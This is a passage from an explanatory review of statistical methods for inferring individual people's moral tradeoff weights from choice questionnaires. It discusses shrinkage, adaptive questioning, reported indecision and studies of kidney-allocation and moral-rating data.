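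| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 45% | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 79% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 600 | 97% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Ignoring the answers and assigning everyone the population average gives a typical error of 0.50. With 13 answers per person, this is more accurate than using each person's answers alone. Combining the population average with the person's answers is more accurate than either, and across the population it reduces the error as much as 16 extra answers from each person would. After 600 answers, the population average hardly affects the estimate.

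The result is sensitive to the population spread, which is also an estimate. If the researcher wrongly put the spread at 0.25, the population average would count as much as 64 answers instead of 16, and a person's own 13 answers would make up only 17% of their estimate. This is one reason to choose the starting distribution carefully in hierarchical Bayes.

Revelt and Train tested the approach on simulated people whose true weights they knew. They built 50 datasets of 300 people, who chose among three options described by four features. Two of the weights were the same for everyone, and the other two varied from person to person, each with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the results for the two that varied.

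| Choices per person | Average error in a weight | Share of the variation between people recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 68% |
| 20 | 0.35 | 79% |
| 50 | 0.24 | 91% |

Revelt and Train report the standard deviation of the individual estimates, which reaches 0.82 after ten choices, and warn that it overstates how much the researcher has learned. The last column squares this standard deviation to give the share of the variance that the estimates account for.

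The shares in the table are close to n/(n + 5), so the shrinkage formula describes the simulation well. The population average counts as about five answers here instead of 16, mainly because these simulated people differ from one another twice as much as those in the earlier example. The conditions were also favorable, because the simulated people followed the logit model exactly and the researchers used the true population distribution instead of estimating one.

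### A test on electricity customers

Revelt and Train then applied the method to 361 residential electricity customers, who had each answered 8 to 12 questions. Every question offered four hypothetical suppliers, which differed in price, contract length, type of rate, and whether the supplier was the local utility, another well-known company or an unfamiliar one.

The individual estimates differed a great deal. The average customer would pay about 0.25 cents more per kilowatt-hour to make a contract one year shorter. The first customer in the data appeared willing to pay about 0.2 cents more to make it a year longer, and the third about 0.45 cents more to make it a year shorter. The individual estimates for contract length captured about 70% of the estimated variance between customers.

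To test the estimates, Revelt and Train set aside each customer's last choice and tried to predict it. When they used only the population distribution, the supplier the customer chose had an average predicted probability of 35%, compared with 25% from guessing. Adding the customer's earlier choices raised this to 50%.

The earlier answers improved the prediction for 260 customers, by an average of 26 percentage points, and worsened it for the other 101, by an average of 12 points. Revelt and Train suggest several reasons for the worse predictions. The questionnaire's designers made each question quite different from the rest, so the last one may have involved a tradeoff the customer had not faced before. Some customers may also have answered erratically.

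Another possible reason is that the researchers had dropped features that did not matter significantly to customers as a group but may have mattered to a few of them. The same could easily happen with moral choices. If only one person in twenty cares how long a patient has waited, a researcher might remove waiting time from the model and then wrongly attribute that person's answers to something else.

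An even simpler method, which treated each customer's conditional mean as their true weights, gave the chosen supplier an average probability of 55% to 56%. A forecaster can raise this kind of average by pushing every prediction toward certainty, even if that makes the predictions overconfident, so the result doesn't show that it is better to ignore the uncertainty.

### People unlike the average

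Shrinkage reduces the error for the population as a whole, but not for everyone. In the example with a spread of 0.5, suppose the population's average weight on dependents is also 0.5. Someone who thinks dependents should not count at all has a true weight of zero, but their estimated weight will average 0.28 after 13 answers and 0.11 after 60.

Someone who holds a feature against a patient may even get an estimate with the wrong sign. With 13 answers, the average estimate is positive for anyone whose true weight is above −0.62. People whose true weight is more than 0.9 from the population average would get a more accurate estimate from their own 13 answers alone, without shrinkage. If weights are normally distributed in the population, this is about 7% of people.

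Errors can affect more people if the researcher assumes the wrong shape for the population's distribution of weights. Suppose half the population gives dependents a weight of zero and the other half a weight of 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, as before, but nobody is near the average. If one person's 60 answers alone give an estimate of exactly zero, a researcher who assumes a normal curve will move that estimate to 0.11. A researcher who knows there are two groups will be more than 99.9% sure that the person belongs to the first, and will estimate a weight of practically zero.

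Moral preferences may well form groups like this. In *Computer Says I Don't Know*, Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) analyzed the choices of 99 Dutch car commuters, who each accepted or rejected 16 transport policies. The policies changed vehicle tax, travel time, serious injuries and deaths. The researchers used a latent class model, which divides the population into a few groups and estimates separate weights for each.

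The researchers settled on three groups. About 14% of the population seemed to care only about lower taxes, 65% wanted improvements on everything, especially injuries, and 22% cared most about travel time. Twenty minutes of commuting counted 2.3 times as much as 100 serious injuries a year for this last group, but 0.17 times as much for the largest group.

Martinho and colleagues used three groups because they thought four or more would be too many to interpret, although four fit better even after a penalty for complexity. The grouping made little difference to decisions on behalf of everyone. Replacing the three groups with a single set of weights changed the favored policy in only 85 of 5,000 randomly generated pairs. But a single set of weights would badly misrepresent individual commuters.

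Revelt and Train describe a way to check the assumed shape of the population distribution. If the shape is right, averaging all the individual distributions should reproduce the population distribution. In the electricity study, three of their four models allowed some customers to like time-of-day rates for no sensible economic reason. In the version with normal curves, the estimated population average for this weight was −8.3, but the individual estimates averaged −9.2. A model that allowed only negative weights fit the data better, and its two averages nearly matched. The check is not fully reliable, however, because the mismatch almost disappeared when they ignored the uncertainty in their population estimates, and they could not explain why.

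Differences in consistency can also distort individual estimates. Revelt and Train gave every customer the same weight on price, partly because models in which every weight varies tend to be unstable. A customer who answers very consistently should have larger weights on everything, including price. If the price weight is fixed, the model can fit this customer's answers better only by increasing the other weights, so the customer may seem to care more about the local utility relative to price than they do. Louviere and colleagues criticize top-down models more broadly for commonly assuming equal noise for everyone, and cite work showing that the estimates are biased when this assumption is false.

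### What sample-size rules measure

Guides to choice surveys contain rules for how large a sample should be, but these rules concern the population's weights. A common one, from Johnson and Orme, recommends a number of people N such that

N > 500c/(t × a)

where c is the largest number of levels that any feature has, t is the number of questions per person, and a is the number of options per question. *Preferences for postpartum pelvic floor muscle rehabilitation among pregnant women* uses ten questions with three options each and features with up to four levels, so the rule recommends at least 67 people.

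The rule depends only on the total number of answers, so it applies equally to 67 people who answer ten questions each and one person who answers 667. Only the 667-question questionnaire would come close to being enough to estimate one person's weights.

De Bekker-Grob and colleagues point out that such rules aren't meant to be accurate, and that 49 of the 69 studies did not clearly report any method for choosing their sample size. They propose a calculation based on the effect a researcher wants to detect:

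N > ((z₁ + z₂) × σ/d)²

Here d is the size of the average weight, σ is the standard error that a single respondent's answers would give, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the risks of a false positive and a false negative that the researcher accepts. With the usual choices, z₁ + z₂ is about 2.48.

In the running example, the average weight is 0.5 and each person answers 13 questions. The variance per person is 0.25 from differences between people plus 4/13 from noise, or 0.56 in total. With these values, the formula gives a sample size of 14 people, whose 182 answers are probably enough to show that the population's average weight on the feature is positive. But the 95% interval for any one person's weight, based on their own 13 answers, is more than two units wide.

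Recruiting more people improves the estimate of one person's weight only by improving the estimate of the population distribution. Even when the researcher knows that distribution perfectly, the typical error in one person's weight after 13 answers is 0.37. Reducing the error further requires more information from that person.

### Learning about a population from one or two answers each

A top-down researcher still needs to know how the population varies, and many surveys get very few answers from each person. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study what researchers can learn from such data. They scale each person's weights to length one, and assume that answers have no noise and that the researcher can ask about any combination of feature differences.

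One comparison per person is provably enough to learn the population's average weights, if the researcher chooses each person's question at random from all possible directions. Suppose we averaged the directions of all the questions one person could be asked, counting a question as zero if they would pick option B. The parts at right angles to the person's weights would cancel by symmetry, so the average would point the same way as the weights. With five features, it would be 0.19 times as long. Averaging across people therefore gives the population's average weights, multiplied by 0.19.

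The number of people needed for an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is of the order

(m/ε²) × log(1/δ)

where m is the number of features. For five features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,500 people, leaving out constants.

However, researchers can't learn how much people differ by asking each person for only one comparison. Suppose half of one population favors patients with dependents and the other half favors patients without them equally strongly. In another population, nobody cares about dependents, but people disagree in the same way about whether to favor younger or older patients. Both populations would split 50–50 on every question, so researchers couldn't tell them apart however many people answered.

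Asking the same people a second question solves this. Suppose both questions offer a patient with dependents and one without, but age favors the patient with dependents in one question and the other patient in the other. Only the first population will then answer consistently about dependents. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the entire distribution of weights, including any separate groups. One comparison is enough if each person also reports whether their preference is stronger than a fixed threshold, and this holds for almost any threshold. The two-comparison result extends to noisy answers, such as those of the logit model.

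The researcher has to know which answers came from the same person. According to Ge and colleagues, datasets used to train language models typically omit this information, so the researcher effectively has only one comparison per person.

Identifying the distribution of weights from two comparisons per person may take a very large number of people. A distribution's first moment is its average, its second describes its spread, and higher moments describe its shape in more detail. For the fourth moment with five features, the upper bound on the number of people needed is about two million times as large with two comparisons per person as with four. The real difference may be much smaller, since both figures are upper bounds.

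Even if the distribution of weights in the population were fully known, most individuals' weights would remain uncertain. In the shrinkage example, a person's own two answers would make up only 11% of the estimate of their weights.

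## Simulations of adaptive questions and reported indecision

Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so researchers can't directly measure the error in an estimate. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the weights, generates answers from them, and measures exactly how close a method's estimate comes to the chosen weights. Simulations can also show how well a method works when answers violate its assumptions, but not how often real people's answers do.

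### Choosing each question by expected information

The bisection algorithm described earlier discards part of the possible weights after every answer, so one mistaken answer can ruin it. Bayesian adaptive questioning keeps every possibility and changes only its probability:

1. Start with a probability distribution over the possible weights.
2. Score a set of candidate questions by how much, on average, the answer to each would reduce uncertainty about the weights.
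3. Ask the question with the highest score.
4. Update the distribution with Bayes' rule and return to step 2.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, give a convenient way to calculate the score:

information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the weights were known

Shannon entropy again measures uncertainty, here in bits, so a fair coin toss has 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. As in the earlier example, the researcher thinks a dependent is worth either five or fifteen years of life, with equal odds, but the person now gives each year a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.1.

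| Question | Chance of choosing the first option if a dependent is worth 5 years | The same chance if a dependent is worth 15 years | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the ratio were known | Information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten extra years or one dependent | 82% | 18% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Thirty extra years or one dependent | 99.9% | 98.9% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
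| Two identical patients | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The ten-year question scores highest because the two possible ratios lead to different, fairly confident predictions. If the person picks the extra years, a ratio of five becomes 4.5 times as likely as a ratio of fifteen, and the researcher uses those odds to score the next questions.

A rule that scored questions only by how uncertain the answer is would rate the question about identical patients as highly as the ten-year question. Houlsby and colleagues note that such rules can get stuck asking about near-ties. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which is about robots that learn what people want, describes a similar problem with volume removal, an established method for choosing questions. Volume removal can lead the robot to ask people to compare two equally good options, which they find hard.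 Scoring questions by information avoids this because it accounts for how confidently the person could answer.

Finding the best sequence of questions in advance is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for large problems. Researchers therefore pick one question at a time, and Houlsby and colleagues cite results showing that this can work nearly as well as the best sequence.

### What "I cannot decide" adds

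Flanigan and Si used Bayesian adaptive questioning to test whether researchers would learn faster if people could say they were undecided. They simulated 40 people, each with five weights that sum to one. They drew the weights from a distribution that favors a few strong priorities, so a person's largest weight is above 0.6 on average. Each feature runs from 0 to 1. In a forced choice, a simulated person picks the better option 73% of the time when the options differ in value by 0.1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 0.3. In each round, the algorithm scores 50 random questions and selects the best one, for up to 100 rounds.

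In their model of indecision, a person adds up the evidence for each option separately. Suppose years and dependents both have a weight of 0.5, patient A is ahead by 0.8 on years, and patient B is ahead by 0.6 on dependents. The evidence is then 0.40 for A and 0.30 for B, for a total of 0.70 and a difference of 0.10. A person is *indifferent* if the total is below a threshold, and *conflicted* if the difference is less than a set fraction of the total. If the threshold and the fraction are both 0.4, this person is conflicted, because 0.10 is less than 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.28. If A were ahead by only 0.3 and B by 0.2, the total would be 0.25 and the person would be indifferent.

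A report of conflict is informative because it sets both a lower and an upper bound on the ratio of the weights. With a threshold of 0.4, it means that neither option has more than 2.33 times as much evidence as the other. Ignoring noise, conflict in the example means that the weight on dependents is between 0.57 and 3.1 times the weight on years. A forced choice of A would show only that this ratio is below 1.33. Choosing A when "I cannot decide" was available would show that the ratio is at most 0.57, so offering that answer makes decisive choices more informative too.

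The table shows the results with both thresholds at 0.4. Weight error is the sum of the absolute errors in the five weights and can be at most 2. Average regret is given as a share of the typical gap in value between the best and worst of five candidates.

| Treatment of indecision | Weight error after 100 questions | Average regret after 25 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The algorithm uses reports of indecision | 0.014 | 0.03% |
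| People always choose, following the logit model | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| The algorithm discards undecided answers | 0.34 | 1.8% |

When the algorithm used the reports of indecision, the weight error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. If the error from forced choices kept shrinking in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers, it would take about 1,000 answers to reach 0.05 and 13,000 to reach 0.014.

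Discarding undecided answers wastes questions and skews the remaining data, which come mostly from questions where one option was well ahead. With both thresholds at 0.6, the error after 100 questions was 0.62 when the algorithm discarded these answers and 0.012 when it used them. Forced choices did better than reports of indecision only at the highest thresholds, where people are undecided about most questions. Flanigan and Si consider this comparison unrealistic because it assumes that people who are undecided about nearly everything still follow the logit model perfectly when forced to choose.

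The algorithm learned almost as fast when people gave the same answer whether they were indifferent or conflicted, so a questionnaire may not need to ask which they are. It also made little difference when the algorithm didn't know the thresholds in advance, or when it had to estimate a flexible noise curve instead of using a logistic one.

### When undecided people have to choose

If a questionnaire has no undecided option, people must choose even when they are undecided. Flanigan and Si simulated three ways they might do this, with both thresholds at 0.25. The simulated people followed the logit model when they had a clear preference, and the algorithm assumed they always followed it. Each run continued until the estimate had changed by less than 0.01 on five questions in a row.

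| How undecided people choose | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their most important relevant feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Worst-case regret is the largest loss on any possible set of candidates, as a share of the largest possible gap in value. Weight errors were 14% to 24% of the maximum. When people followed their most important feature, the algorithm overestimated that feature's weight in 38 of 40 runs, by an average of 0.13 across all runs. When people favored candidates like themselves, the algorithm usually gave too much weight to the features on which they themselves scored highly. Coin flips did not bias the weights in either of these ways.

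Wrong weights can still lead to good decisions on average because most mistakes happen when two patients are nearly tied, as in the earlier example of a dependent worth five years. Suppose a person's true weights are 0.6 on years and 0.4 on dependents, and a researcher infers 0.75 and 0.25. The weight error is 0.30, or 15% of the maximum. If the features of two patients are random and independent, the researcher picks the wrong patient in about 8% of pairs, but the average regret is only about 1.7% of the average difference in value between two patients.

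The same mistake can lead to a bad choice in a particular case. If A is ahead by slightly more than a third of the scale on years and B by the full scale on dependents, the inferred weights narrowly favor A. Under the true weights, A's advantage is worth 0.2 and B's is worth 0.4, so the regret from choosing A is about 20% of the largest possible gap.

Favoring similar candidates causes the most regret because a person's own features may have nothing to do with their priorities. Someone who follows their most important feature at least makes mistakes in favor of something they value. Average regret was low partly because Flanigan and Si tested random candidates, and many of those choices are easy. A committee that used the weights only for difficult cases would probably see higher average regret.

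### Whether real indecision follows these rules

The benefit of reporting indecision probably depends heavily on how sharp the threshold for indifference is. With a threshold of 0.4, a simulated person always reports indifference when the total evidence is 0.39 and never does when it is 0.41. Choices between the options are noisy, but this boundary is exact, so the algorithm can locate it almost as if the answers were noise-free. This would help explain why the error falls so far below the error from forced choices. Flanigan and Si kept the boundary exact when the algorithm had to learn the thresholds or the noise curve, so those tests don't show what would happen if the boundary were blurred.

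Real people can also be undecided for other reasons. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked 62 people 15 questions about who should receive a kidney and let them answer "flip a coin". Another 60 people answered the same questions but had to choose a patient. The first group chose the coin flip 30% of the time.

In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient in each question got 83% of the votes. In the group that could also choose a coin flip, the figure was 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient, and 89% if flips are ignored. McElfresh and colleagues found that both figures differed significantly from 83%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, forcing a choice would have turned about 71% of the coin flips into votes for the more popular patient. So people who prefer not to choose often still lean one way, at least as a group, unlike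 the simulated people who flip coins.

Small differences seem to be one reason people decline to choose. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who differ only in that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly chose the patient who drinks less, but most preferred a coin flip when that was an option.

In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues gave each person 40 questions and compared several explanations of their indecision. Of the 132 people who had the option to flip a coin, 26 never did. For each of the other 106, the researchers fitted models to half of the person's answers and tested the models on the other half.

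| Best-fitting model | People |
| --- | --- |
| Undecided when the options are close in value | 29 |
| Undecided when both options are attractive | 22 |
| Undecided when the options are far apart in value | 11 |
| Undecided when both options are unattractive | 8 |
| Standard logit | 5 |
| Random answers | 1 |
| Neural network | 30 |

The neural network fit its training answers almost perfectly but typically predicted the remaining answers badly. With only 20 answers per person to fit and 20 to check, some people's best model may also have come first by chance. Still, the results give little support for assuming that everyone is undecided for the same reason. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), an earlier study of how robots should question people, used only the first explanation in the table, that people answer "About Equal" when the difference is too small to perceive. Flanigan and Si's idea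 of conflict combines how close the options are in value with how attractive both are.

Assuming the wrong reason for indecision can badly distort the estimated weights. Suppose a person values years and dependents equally, patient A is ahead by 0.8 on years, and patient B is ahead by 0.2 on dependents. Flanigan and Si's model with thresholds of 0.4 predicts that the person will choose A. If the person instead asks for a coin flip because both patients seem deserving, the algorithm will treat this as evidence that the two advantages are similarly important. Ignoring noise, the model allows indecision here only if the weight on dependents is at least 1.7 times the weight on years. Flanigan and Si's simulations don't include this kind of error, because the algorithms that use reports of indecision always assume the correct rule.

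People might also say they are undecided just to save effort, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. For evidence that indecision is common, they searched the 20 kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues for signs such as hedging, self-correction and discomfort with choosing. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and in eight they found signs on at least two of the three questions. However, the interviewers expected all three questions to be difficult and encouraged people to explain their reasoning, so indecision may be less common in an ordinary questionnaire.

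### When adaptive questions lose their advantage

Adaptive questions depend on the algorithm's current estimate of a person's weights, so they may be less useful when that estimate rests on a false assumption. In simulations published in 2024, Keswani and colleagues compared random questions with two adaptive methods, the Bayesian method and one that asked the question closest to a tie under the current estimate. Each test used 50 simulated people, who answered between 5 and 50 questions about patients with 3 to 15 features. The researchers measured how often the inferred weights predicted a person's choices on 1,000 new questions.

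Both adaptive methods beat random questions when people had stable weights, answered without noise, and valued each option as a weighted sum of the listed features. The researchers then broke these assumptions one at a time.

**Changing preferences.** Some simulated people changed their weights once, after about 10, 20 or 30 questions. For example, they might start to consider only their most important feature, or switch to entirely new weights. With five features and an early switch to the most important one, the Bayesian method overtook random questions within 10 questions of the change. After a switch to entirely new weights, it took up to 20 questions.

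With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the run, and sometimes did worse. Answers from before the change stay in the data and mislead every method, and in adaptive methods they also affect which questions come next. Smaller changes did less harm. When people went from using all the features to using their top four, both adaptive methods recovered and stayed ahead of random questions.

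A researcher could give less weight to early answers, but only if there is reason to think people were still forming their views. If their preferences were stable, this would waste good data. Keswani and colleagues based the test on evidence that real people's inferred weights can differ from day to day.

Some simulated people used if-then rules that didn't match the kind of model being fitted, such as caring whether a patient is over 50 but not about the exact age. With many features, the Bayesian method was only slightly more accurate than random questions after 30 answers. With few features, both adaptive methods were about as accurate as random questions or worse.

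Other simulated people let one feature change the importance of another, for example by counting dependents more when the patient is young. Adaptive questions kept their advantage when these interactions were few relative to the number of features. Leaving out features that people cared about lowered every method's accuracy and narrowed the gap between methods. Including interactions from the start can reduce these problems, but it gives the algorithm more weights to estimate.

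Keswani and colleagues tested two kinds of noise. One kind, *response noise*, randomly disturbs the comparison after the person has valued both options. The Bayesian method outperformed random questions even when this noise was large. At a noise level of 2, it began to outperform them after about 20 questions. The method that looks for near-ties lost its advantage as the noise grew.

With *preference noise*, the weights vary randomly from question to question. With this kind of noise, the two adaptive methods had little advantage at almost every level, and all methods learned the weights poorly above a level of 1.

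However, part of this contrast comes from the amount of noise, not just the kind. Features run from 1 to 10, so with five features, the values of two random patients typically differ by about 5. Response noise at level 2 typically shifts that difference by about 2 and reverses roughly one in eight answers to random questions. Preference noise at level 1 typically shifts the difference by about 4.

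The kind of noise still matters. A researcher can overcome response noise by asking about patients who differ more, but preference noise grows with those differences.

Keswani and colleagues suggest comparing adaptive methods with a fixed set of questions that revealed a lot about earlier participants, since this would be a tougher test than a comparison with random questions. The fixed set would not depend on a new person's first few answers.

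Adaptive questioning has also worked at roughly the expected speed with real people. In the heart-transplant survey, Zilberstein and colleagues needed about 40 questions per person (range 17 to 74) to reach their accuracy target of 0.05, which matched their simulations. This match can't confirm that the estimated weights were right, because nobody knows the participants' true weights. The average also covers only people who finished, since the researchers removed those who gave up, which happened after 8.3 questions on average.

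## How well a few answers predict a person's other moral choices

Researchers can test someone's inferred weights without knowing the true ones. They fit the weights to some of the person's answers and use them to predict the rest. Many moral questions have a popular answer, so the accuracy of these predictions should be compared with that of always guessing the popular answer. In the forced-choice version of McElfresh and colleagues' kidney questionnaire, always predicting the more popular patient would have been right 83% of the time.

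### One or two numbers per person

The simplest measures estimate a single tradeoff, between one's own interests and someone else's. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced a questionnaire with six main items. In each item, the person picks one of nine ways to divide money between themselves and a stranger. In one item, the options range from 100 for oneself and 50 for the stranger to the reverse. In another, the person always gets 85 and chooses how much the stranger gets, from 15 to 85.

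The six answers produce one score, an angle:

angle = arctan((average given to the stranger − 50)/(average kept − 50))

Someone who keeps an average of 85 and gives an average of 70 scores arctan(20/35), or about 30 degrees. An angle near zero means the person looks after their own payoff and ignores the stranger's. A negative angle means they tend to leave the stranger worse off.

When people took the test twice, their two scores correlated at about 0.9, so roughly nine tenths of the variation between people was stable. In the earlier shrinkage example, where the population average counted as much as 16 forced choices, reaching that share would take 144 forced choices per person. But the second session repeated the same six items, so the correlation doesn't show how well the score predicts other moral choices.

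A single angle also hides why someone gives. One person may want equal payoffs, while another wants the largest total. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, separated these motives with two parameters per person. Each participant made 50 decisions about dividing money with someone else, and the cost of giving changed from one decision to the next. The researchers described each person's preferences with the formula

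value = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on one's own payoff. The parameter ρ is close to 1 for people who care mainly about the total, and strongly negative for people who care mainly about equality.

Suppose three people all have α = 0.5 and 100 units of money to divide. If each unit they give up is worth one unit to the other person, all three keep 50. If each unit is worth two to the other person, the person with ρ = −1 keeps 59, the person with ρ = 0 keeps 50 and the person with ρ = 0.5 keeps 33. A few decisions at different prices therefore reveal ρ, which no number of decisions at the one-for-one price would do.

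### Why a position on a scale says more than a choice

Both methods get more from each answer than a forced choice would. If a person answers without noise, a yes or no can at best halve the range of possible tradeoffs. A choice among nine positions can narrow the range to a ninth, about as much as three yes-or-no answers.

When answers are noisy, the advantage of reporting a value difference over making a forced choice depends on the question. By the earlier formula, a forced choice provides p(1 − p) units of information about the value difference between two options, which is at most 1/4 and falls as the answer becomes more predictable. If the person could report the noisy difference itself, each report would provide 1/3 of a unit, however far apart the options were.

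| Chance of choosing the preferred option | Information from a choice | Information from a report on a scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 88% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.33 |

A well-chosen forced choice is therefore nearly as informative as a rating on a scale. The scale helps most when the researcher doesn't yet know which options the person finds evenly matched. This calculation assumes that people use the whole scale and that a given distance on it always means the same thing. If someone marks the end of the scale, the researcher learns only that the person's judgment is at least that strong.

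### Three scores from 24 dilemmas

Psychologists use the CNI test to measure three tendencies: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). It has six scenarios, each in four versions that differ in whether a norm forbids or requires an action and whether the action does more good than harm.

The model behind the test treats each answer as a sequence of up to three steps. The person follows the consequences with probability C. If they don't, they follow the norm with probability N, and if they follow neither, they choose inaction with probability I. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. When a forbidden action would do more good than harm, the person acts with probability

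0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.52

When the action would do more harm than good, the first term disappears and the probability is 0.12. The two probabilities differ by 0.40, which is C.

Each person answers only six dilemmas of each type, so these frequencies are very uncertain. The dilemmas in which a norm requires the action give a second estimate of C, but averaging the two estimates still leaves a standard error of about 0.18. The test's creators considered individual scores from 24 answers unreliable, and later work doubled the number of dilemmas.

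In *Scoring Individual Moral Inclination for the CNI Test*, Chen, Lugu and colleagues (2024) tried to get individual scores from the original 24 dilemmas. They used item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate a student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Their model gives each person three scores and estimates how much each dilemma raises or lowers the probability of each of the three steps. The estimates for the dilemmas draw on answers from all 161 participants, which helps in interpreting any one person's answers.

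The new scores for C and N correlated at 0.85 and 0.83 with those from the older method, but the correlation for I was only 0.50. Agreement between two ways of scoring the same data doesn't show that either predicts new choices. A link with a separate questionnaire is better evidence that the scores describe the person. People who scored higher on psychopathy tended to score lower on N, with a correlation of −0.56.

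Chen and colleagues report how well a model predicts each answer from the remaining data (leave-one-out validation), but not how many of each person's choices the scores predict. Their result corresponds to a typical probability of 65% for the answer the person gave (the geometric mean over all 3,864 answers), compared with 50% for guessing. Some of that improvement comes from knowing which answer is popular in each dilemma. A version of the model in which people consider norms before consequences reached only 37%. That is worse than guessing, so this version may have been fitted badly, and the comparison is weak evidence about whether people consider norms or consequences first.

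### Choosing between kidney patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reused data from McElfresh and colleagues on 132 people who each answered 40 randomly generated questions about choosing between kidney patients. The study fitted separate models to 20 of each person's answers and used them to predict the other 20. When people had to pick a patient, a decision tree, which applies a series of if-then rules, was right 77% of the time, and a small neural network was right 82% of the time. When people could also ask for a coin flip, the decision tree was right 71% of the time and the neural network 76%.

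The network has 512 weights between its two inner layers alone, far more than 20 answers could determine. It can still predict well because many sets of weights give the same predictions and the fitting method penalizes large weights. Accurate predictions therefore don't mean that 20 answers revealed anyone's tradeoffs. The average accuracy over 132 people is fairly precise, but one person's accuracy, measured on 20 answers, has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

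*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) used data from two studies in which Boerstler and colleagues had questioned people over repeated sessions. The first study had 15 participants and described patients by four features, and the second had 40 participants and described patients by five. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues fitted models to 70% of each person's answers, tested them on the other 30%, and repeated this with 20 splits.

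| Model for each person | Accuracy with four features | Accuracy with five features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum (logistic) | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum after transforming each feature | 90% | 90% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% |

The researchers' own model, the second in the table, learns how each person simplifies a feature before comparing patients, for example by considering only whether a patient has any dependents. It can also let the effect of one feature depend on another. On average, this flexibility hardly improved the predictions.

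The researchers' more flexible model did change the account of how people decide. For one participant, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 76% for the ordinary weighted sum. In both models, the participant cared most about dependents and drinking and largely ignored past crimes. Only the flexible model showed that a first dependent mattered much more than a second, and that years of life gained mattered only for patients without dependents. A single tradeoff ratio between years and dependents, as in the weighted sum, would misdescribe this person, even though the weighted sum predicts nearly as well.

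Cousins and colleagues tested whether their model could recover such rules by simulating people who used them. One simulated person gave a patient one point for gaining more years than the other, one for having any dependents and one for having waited over six years, then chose with some random noise. From 700 comparisons, the model recovered the thresholds and predicted 76% of another 300 choices, compared with 74% for the weighted sum. These figures are modest partly because of the noise, since even someone who knew the exact rule would correctly predict only 84% of choices between patients one point apart and half of those between tied patients.

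The 90% for real participants is hard to compare with the 82% in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, because the studies used different people, features and questions, and neither reports how accurately the majority's choices would have predicted each person's. Some answers are also easy to predict without knowing anything about the person. For example, if four features vary independently at random, one patient is better on all four in an eighth of the pairs.

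### Fifteen dimensions of wrongdoing

Clearer Thinking, which makes free tools for self-understanding and decision-making, estimated many more weights per person by using ratings instead of choices. In the study, which Over and Greenberg describe in *Research Report*, 359 people in the US each rated the immorality of about 130 actions from a set of 323 short scenarios, using a slider from 0 to 5. In one scenario, a dog dies in an accident and its owner cooks and eats it.

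The researchers started with 38 moral principles, such as dishonesty and causing emotional pain. Two language models graded how strongly each scenario violated each principle, and a human decided when the models disagreed more than slightly. For each participant, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of these grades to that person's ratings. They did not allow negative weights, because they did not believe that anyone considers an action better for violating a moral principle. Whenever a weight came out negative or zero, they removed that principle for that person and refitted the rest.

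The researchers eventually reduced the 38 principles to 15, dropping those that were vague, rarely received a positive weight or hardly improved predictions. With these 15, the median R² was 0.47 and the mean was 0.38. R² is the share of the variation in a person's ratings that the model explains, so 0.47 means the typical error was about 73% of what it would have been if they had predicted the same rating for every scenario. The lower mean suggests the model did much worse for some people.

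Over and Greenberg set aside some of each person's ratings for testing, but they also used predictive accuracy across the same participants to choose the 15 dimensions. This could make the results look slightly better than they would for new people. The public version of the tool accepts as few as 45 ratings, or three per dimension, so its individual results are probably less reliable than results based on about 130 ratings.

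An R² of 0.47 also doesn't show how much the model learned about the individual. Nearly everyone considers drugging someone's drink worse than praising a child's smile, and a model given only the average rating of each scenario would predict this too. The researchers don't report how well those averages would have predicted each person's ratings.

Ratings of the dog scenario suggest that the weights contain some information about the individual. The 118 people who saw the scenario gave it an average rating of 3.3. The average was 4.2 among the 45 with positive weights on both impurity and social taboos, and 1.5 among the 15 with zero weight on both. This comparison is partly circular if a person's rating of the dog scenario helped determine their weights, but one rating out of 130 should have little influence.

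More than half of the participants had eight or fewer positive weights, and nobody had more than 13. Even dishonesty, the dimension that most often had a positive weight, had a weight of zero for 14% of people. A person may still care about a dimension whose weight is zero. For example, if dishonest actions in the study also tend to be unfair, a person's weight on unfairness can account for their dislike of dishonesty.

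### Eight judgments on the Moral Machine

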